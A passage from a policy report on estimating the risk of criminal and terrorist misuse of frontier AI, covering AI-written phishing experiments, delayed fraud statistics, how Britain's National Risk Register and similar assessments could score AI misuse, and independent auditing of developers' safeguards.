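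This example uses invented probabilities to show how the network would work. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the AI available to criminals writes at an expert level. Expert writing produces a credible message 80% of the time, and ordinary writing 30% of the time. Filters let through 20% of messages, and employees open 50% of the credible ones that reach them and 10% of the others. The chance that a message is both delivered and opened is then 6.8%. If a new test proves that the AI does write at an expert level, the chance rises to 8.4%. If defenders then halve the share of messages that get through the filters, it falls to 4.2%.

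An analyst can also reason backwards from a successful attack to the tool behind it. In the same example, learning that an employee has opened a malicious email raises the chance that the criminals had expert-level AI from 60% to only 74%. A successful attack is therefore rather weak evidence about the tool used, and victims who report fraud to the FBI face the same difficulty.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. Networks of this kind simplify heavily, often reducing each step to success or failure, and they go out of date unless someone keeps revising both their structure and their numbers. Security companies may exaggerate phishing to sell products, which would bias the inputs. There is no standard way to turn a test score into a probability, and no set of known outcomes to check the result against. The researchers also say their sample threshold has some of the vagueness they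 criticise in companies' thresholds. The threshold gives no probability or sum of money, so two assessors could agree on every node and still disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

The bigger gap for estimating fraud is that the network ends when the recipient opens the email. An assessor would have to add the number of messages sent, the chance that the recipient then pays, the amount paid and the chance of recovering it.

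### Experiments with AI-written messages

Experiments can supply some of the missing probabilities. In one by Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024), AI researched each target online and wrote a personalized email. 54% of recipients clicked on the link, the same share as for emails by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing emails. The experiment split 101 participants into four groups, so the 95% ranges are wide, at roughly 35–72% for the AI emails and 4–30% for ordinary phishing. The advantage over ordinary phishing is real, but AI could be noticeably better or worse than the experts.

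The uplift depends on the attacker. With AI, someone who used to send generic emails gets four and a half times as many clicks, while an expert attacker gets no more clicks per message but can send far more messages. SaferAI's simulated experts likewise predicted that harm from phishing would increase most, in proportional terms, when the attackers are amateurs.

Some of the improvement also predates language models. The Berkeley report describes an experiment by Seymour and Tully, published in 2018, in which older machine-learning software chose susceptible social media users and wrote to them about their interests. Between 30% and 66% of them clicked. Comparing today's models only with the 12% click rate for ordinary phishing would credit them with gains that criminals could already have made.

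Payments may rise less than clicks, because people who click only when an email is unusually convincing may be warier. If 5% of the people who click on an ordinary phishing email eventually send money, but only 2% of these additional clickers do, the number of payments rises 2.4-fold rather than 4.5-fold. The experiments also tested messages without the usual defences. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails and flagged no legitimate ones. If every inbox had such a filter and criminals didn't adapt to it, only about 1.5% of the AI-written emails would lead to a click. In practice, criminals would adapt, and many small firms would never install the filter.

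These models are now old, and earlier forecasts were too cautious. The Berkeley researchers cite modelling from 2022 in which AI matched human experts, who then achieved a 30% click rate, only under optimistic assumptions about AI progress.

### Plentiful data that arrive late

The millions of fraud cases on record show what criminals were doing some time ago, partly because victims can take a while to notice the fraud. Victims of romance scams, for example, make around ten payments on average before they realise they have been deceived.

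Suppose 100 investment scams begin every six months, and victims report a quarter of them within that period and the rest in the next. Banks then record 100 cases each half-year. If AI doubles the number of new scams, banks will record only 125 cases in the first half-year, because 75 of them date from before the increase. An analyst who sorts cases by when the scam took place will at first see just 50 for the latest period, which looks like a fall from 100.

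Two British sources disagreed in 2026 partly because they dated cases differently. UK Finance, which dates a case by when the bank closes the claim, reported a 19% rise in losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud for 2025. The consultancy Frontier Economics dated scams by when they happened, and the regulator that commissioned its study announced that losses were down. LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year* (2026) explains the difference in dating, but the £73 million in its headline is a net benefit to consumers that includes better reimbursement. Since October 2024 banks have had to refund most victims, which also gives more people a reason to report.

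Fraud records seldom identify the criminals' tools. Мінфін's *У Британії втрати від платіжного шахрайства сягнули майже £660 млн* (2026), a Ukrainian article on British payment fraud, notes that in 21% of authorised cases nobody could establish whether the scam began online, by phone or by email. Establishing whether a chatbot wrote the messages is much harder.

A small random sample of fraud cases might help investigators estimate how many involve AI, even if few victims notice it. Collecting more complaints won't solve that problem. If investigators examined 400 such cases and found AI in 100, they would estimate that 25% of cases involve AI, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 29%. They would need more evidence than the messages, because a well-written email looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. Seized computers and AI developers' account records could settle some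 cases, but mostly those where the criminals have already been caught.

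## How could a national-style assessment cover frontier AI misuse?

British officials use the National Risk Register to compare risks such as floods and terrorist attacks, and they could add AI misuse to it in two ways. They could give it its own entry, with an owner, a worst-case scenario and scores for likelihood and impact. Or they could adjust the scores of existing biological, cyber and crime risks to account for AI.

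The UK government has so far treated AI as a cause of other risks. It added seven risks to its register in July 2026, an update that Defence Online (2026) linked partly to AI making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. Two of the new entries are cyberattacks, one on water infrastructure and one on data infrastructure, but none of the seven is AI misuse as such.

### A separate entry or a cause of existing risks

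A separate entry would make AI misuse hard to overlook, because one department would have to defend the scores and ministers would see them on the same chart as pandemics and power cuts. If AI is listed only as a cause of other risks, a serious new danger can leave their scores unchanged, because each score covers a wide range of probabilities. For example, the UK government gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a 5–25% chance over five years, which scores 4. If the true figure is 15% and AI adds a 1% annual chance of a deliberate epidemic, counting both under the pandemic entry would raise the five-year chance to about 19%, and the score would still be 4.

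Small increases in risk can also go unnoticed when many owners assess them separately. Suppose ten independent cyber risks each rise from 6% to 9%. Each keeps its likelihood score of 4, even though the chance of at least one attack rises from 46% to 61%.

A separate entry for AI misuse is hard to define because a reasonable worst-case scenario describes one event, whereas AI misuse could mean an epidemic, a blackout or a bank theft. If officials choose one of these, they leave out the others, but writing an entry for each will count some attacks twice. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crippling ransomware attack on hospitals, and AI would play a part in half of such attacks. Adding a separate 5% entry for AI-assisted attacks to the existing 10% would wrongly raise the total to 15%. The hospitals would need the same backup systems whether or not the attackers used AI.

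A separate entry might also fail the government's tests. The internal guide published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) lists faults that count against a proposed risk, including a description too specific for officials to complete parts of the assessment and too little evidence to assess the risk at all. An entry for a lone attacker who uses AI to make a virus might have both faults.

Official bodies disagree about how hypothetical a scored risk can be. The register includes "Disease X", a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. The *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) uses a similar method but leaves Disease X out. The agency thought the method unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat, and expected any such disease to resemble a scenario it had already scored. The same reasoning favours treating AI as a cause, since most AI-assisted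 attacks would resemble attacks already in the register.

Treating AI as a cause is probably the better design, but only if all the risk owners make the same assumptions about AI. Otherwise, the owner of the water risk may assume that criminals can use a certain model, while the owner of the data infrastructure risk assumes that the model's developer has blocked their access. One team could write the assumptions for all of them.

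Fraud would still need different treatment because the register leaves it out. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* maps links from AI to fraud, organised crime, cyberattacks, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but does not quantify them. Since fraud is certain to happen, the useful figures would be annual losses with and without AI.

### What the UK's AI risk register does

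The government already has a team that could write the shared assumptions. In February 2025, a minister told UK Parliament that the Central AI Risk Function, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, brings together policymakers and AI experts and maintains a separate AI risk register. A year later another minister, Dan Jarvis, told Parliament that the register covers AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI.

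Ministers have said much less about how it works. In 2024 an MP asked how many risks the department had identified and how many it had put on the register. The reply, reproduced by the website Parallel Parliament, gave no numbers. It said that publication would start that spring and that the team works with the departments, agencies and regulators that own each risk. The answers from 2025 and 2026 describe what the register covers but don't give an entry, a score or a time period. They also don't explain whether a change in the AI register leads anyone to change a score in the National Risk Register.

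Some of the team's information comes from other departments. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to keep a log of AI risks and share it with the team. The toolkit is for departments that use AI, so the logs probably contain more about faulty chatbots than about misuse by criminals. AISI is a better source on misuse. A minister's answer on Parallel Parliament describes AISI's role as building evidence on emerging risks, including how AI could help with chemical and biological weapons and with fraud.

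The AI register would be more useful for national assessments if each entry named the acute risks it affects. For example, if the team recorded that a freely available model could find flaws in industrial control systems, the owners of the water and power risks would have to review their scores.

### Australia's use of the British scale

Australia has no national risk assessment, so researchers there used the British method. The charity Good Ancestors surveyed 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law about five AI threats. The experts estimated how likely each threat was to cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be if it happened. The table gives results for the two misuse threats from Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), with loss of control for comparison.

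| Threat | Experts who thought moderate or greater harm at least 55% likely | Experts who expected catastrophic harm if it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of open-weight models | 52% | 17% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 42% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 54% |

The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) reports that the experts' top priority was access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks. They thought it 40–50% likely to cause harm, and expected 201–1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion of damage a year if it did. The article compares loss of control with pandemics in the British register, and the other AI threats with attacks on critical infrastructure or large attacks with unconventional weapons.

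These comparisons need correcting before use. Britain assesses malicious risks over two years. At a constant rate, a 40–50% chance over five years is an 18–24% chance over two, which scores 4 instead of 5. The labels also differ, since "moderate" harm starts at about nine deaths in the Australian survey and at 41 in the British register.

A more serious problem is that the likelihood and the severity refer to different events. Suppose there is a 45% chance of at least moderate harm, and a third of such cases would kill more than 200 people. The chance of an event that deadly is then 15%, so plotting the 45% against the higher death toll makes the event look three times as likely as it is. British officials avoid this by scoring the likelihood of the worst-case scenario itself.

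The two misuse threats also overlap, since an attacker could remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and then use it to help build a weapon. Good Ancestors campaigns for stronger AI rules, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the survey. The researchers have published their definitions and scenarios so that regulators can repeat it.

### One estimate on the British scale

Righetti's estimate is easier to convert because he gives annual probabilities for a defined event, an epidemic that a lone attacker starts on purpose. If the annual chance is *p* and stays constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in two years is:

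1 − (1 − *p*)²

The table applies this to the central estimates and 90% ranges from Righetti and his 11 reviewers, before any new safeguards.

| Estimate | Annual chance | Two-year chance | UK likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, without the AI advances | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.30% (0.04–2.8%) | 2 (1–3) |
| Righetti, with them | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 1.99% (0.3–24%) | 3 (2–4) |
| Reviewers, without the AI advances | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | Just under 0.2% (0.02–2%) | 1 (1–3) |
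| Reviewers, with them | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 1.2% (just under 0.2% to 6.5%) | 3 (1–4) |

Righetti concludes that these AI advances would move the risk into a more concerning category on a register like Britain's, and both sets of central estimates support him. But the size of the move depends on where the boundaries between bands fall. Righetti's estimate rises almost sevenfold and its score goes up by one point, while the reviewers' estimate rises sixfold and its score goes up by two. If the reviewers' starting estimate had been 0.101% a year instead of 0.1%, it would have scored 2, and their score would also have gone up by only one point.

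The ranges are a bigger problem than the bands. With the AI advances, Righetti's range runs from a score of 2 to a 4, and its upper end is just short of the 25% needed for a 5. The reviewers' range covers four of the five scores. A minister who saw only a 3 on the chart would not know how wide these ranges are.

Officials also can't copy a worldwide estimate into a British register without adjusting it. Righetti counts potential attackers and deaths everywhere, and Britain has a little under 1% of the world's population. If British residents are as likely as anyone else to attempt an attack, the chance over two years of an epidemic that starts with an attacker in Britain is about 0.02%, even with the AI advances. That chance scores 1, and the score would be the same if British residents were five times as likely as others to make an attempt.

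However, an epidemic that starts abroad can spread to Britain. If half did, the two-year chance would be just under 1%, which scores 2. The impact score depends on the size of the epidemic. If deaths were in proportion to population, an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people worldwide would kill about 21,000 in Britain and score 5. One that killed 10,000 worldwide, the smallest epidemic Righetti counts, would kill about 85 in Britain and score 3. Officials would therefore have to specify where the attack starts and how many British deaths it causes before they could score it.

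### Separating the target's defences from the model's safeguards

For AI misuse, Britain's single likelihood score would combine the developer's safeguards with the target's defences. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a capable group will attack a utility within two years. Safeguards prevent three-quarters of such groups from getting useful help from the model. Groups with help succeed 40% of the time and groups without it 4% of the time, so the chance of a successful attack is 2.6%, which scores 3. If somebody then publishes an equally capable model without safeguards, the chance rises to 8%, which scores 4. A minister who sees only the score might blame the utility, although its defences have not changed.

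Scoring defences and safeguards separately would take more work. For defences, the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes using standard indicators of how vulnerable and resilient a society is to advanced AI, with methods adapted from other fields. For safeguards, people would need to test them repeatedly by trying to defeat them.

Attackers can also choose between models, so a good score for one developer's safeguards means little if a rival's are weak. Publishing the scores would show attackers which models are easiest to misuse. Officials could reduce both problems by scoring the least protected model that is capable enough for the attack and keeping the results for individual models secret.

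### Showing how much AI adds, and how uncertain it is

Scoring a risk's likelihood twice, once without AI and once with it, would show how much of the risk is due to AI. Experts can supply the estimates for both scores. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual chance of a major epidemic at 0.3% without certain AI capabilities and 1.5% with them. Over two years, these become 0.6% and 3.0%, which score 2 and 3 for likelihood.

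The main cost is experts' time. At SaferAI's figure of $10,000 per cyber scenario, 20 scenarios would cost $200,000, which is very little for a government. Recruiting the experts may be harder than paying them, because few of the specialists SaferAI approached agreed to take part.

Emergency planning should use the score with AI, because hospitals have to prepare for the patients they will get, however the attackers planned the attack. But a government deciding whether to restrict a model also needs the score without AI, even if it describes a world that no longer exists, to work out how much difference AI makes. Officials could define the baseline as the tools available at the end of 2022, so that it doesn't rise with each new release.

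Each of the two scores should also have a numerical range. UKHSA shows uncertainty with arrows that cross no band boundary when confidence is high, one when it is moderate and two when it is low. An arrow shows which scores are plausible, but a 90% credible interval also lets readers estimate the average. If Righetti's results with the AI advances are lognormal with the interval he reports, they average about 3.4% a year, or roughly 6% over two years. That average scores 4, while his central estimate, which gives less weight to the worst possibilities, scores 3.

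To produce good ranges, departments would have to train and test their estimators. Wide ranges also make it easier for officials to pick whichever end suits their budget. The government could limit this by deciding in advance whether the average or the upper end determines spending.

### Naming sources and updating scores

Every input should have a named source, so that readers can tell a police record from one analyst's guess. Righetti's report, for example, includes the figures behind its rate of plots against American presidents, so readers can spot the mistake in that rate. Under the published British method, readers see only the final score, so they couldn't catch a similar mistake.

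Recording the source of each input takes time, and agencies can't name informants. A more awkward problem is that officials may prefer a weak published number to a well-founded judgement they can't cite. Officials could label inputs by type, such as "intelligence assessment", "company test" or "expert estimate", and keep the details in the classified version. They could then cite a judgement as long as somebody put their name to it.

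Scores also need updating when a major model appears. The UK government published the current register on 14 July 2026. Twenty-four days later, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The government describes its assessment as a dynamic process and updates the register at "appropriate intervals", but it doesn't list the release of a new model as a reason for an update.

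It would be better to reassess a risk when a result contradicts an assumption behind its score than after every model release. Reassessing every risk after every release would exhaust the experts, and frequent changes would make it hard to compare one year with the next. Planners also can't rebuild stockpiles every month. For example, a risk's owner could write that its score holds only while no model has broken into a hardened test network unaided. AISI's December results would then have triggered a review.

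### Who would supply the evidence, and who would check it

No single organisation has all the evidence. Intelligence agencies know most about who wants to carry out an attack, and utilities and hospitals know their own weaknesses. Developers have their test results, records of banned accounts and the details of their safeguards. Researchers also withhold details, though Righetti says he may share some of his with decision-makers on request.

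Governments already have ways to handle secret evidence. The Cabinet Office (2023) left highly sensitive information out of that year's public register in a few cases, to protect national security or commercial confidentiality. Company evidence is harder to obtain and to trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that developers usually give outsiders access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and can influence what the outsiders test, when they test it and what they publish. Even small exaggerations can matter a lot. If a developer says its safeguards stop 95% of attackers but they stop only 80%, four times as many get through as the risk owner assumed.

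Brundage and colleagues propose independent auditors with secure access to companies' confidential information. The auditors would check companies' claims about misuse and other risks, and review them again after a new release or a serious incident. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which the companies closest to the frontier should reach soon, gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. For now, a risk owner who receives an audited figure should allow for the chance that the company misled the auditor.

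Auditors might also be lenient with companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American body that oversees financial auditors. Several of these researchers work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits. These safeguards would apply to those organisations too.

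Whoever checks the final score has to see both the evidence about a developer's safeguards and the intelligence about terrorist groups. An auditor who has verified the safeguards can't check what an intelligence agency believes about a group. AISI is an obvious candidate, but it would be reviewing its own tests. A small panel of outside experts with security clearance would be more independent, but its members would need to be able to question the risk owner, the agencies and AISI. The panel could publish its own range next to the owner's, so the public could see how far they disagreed without seeing the secret evidence.
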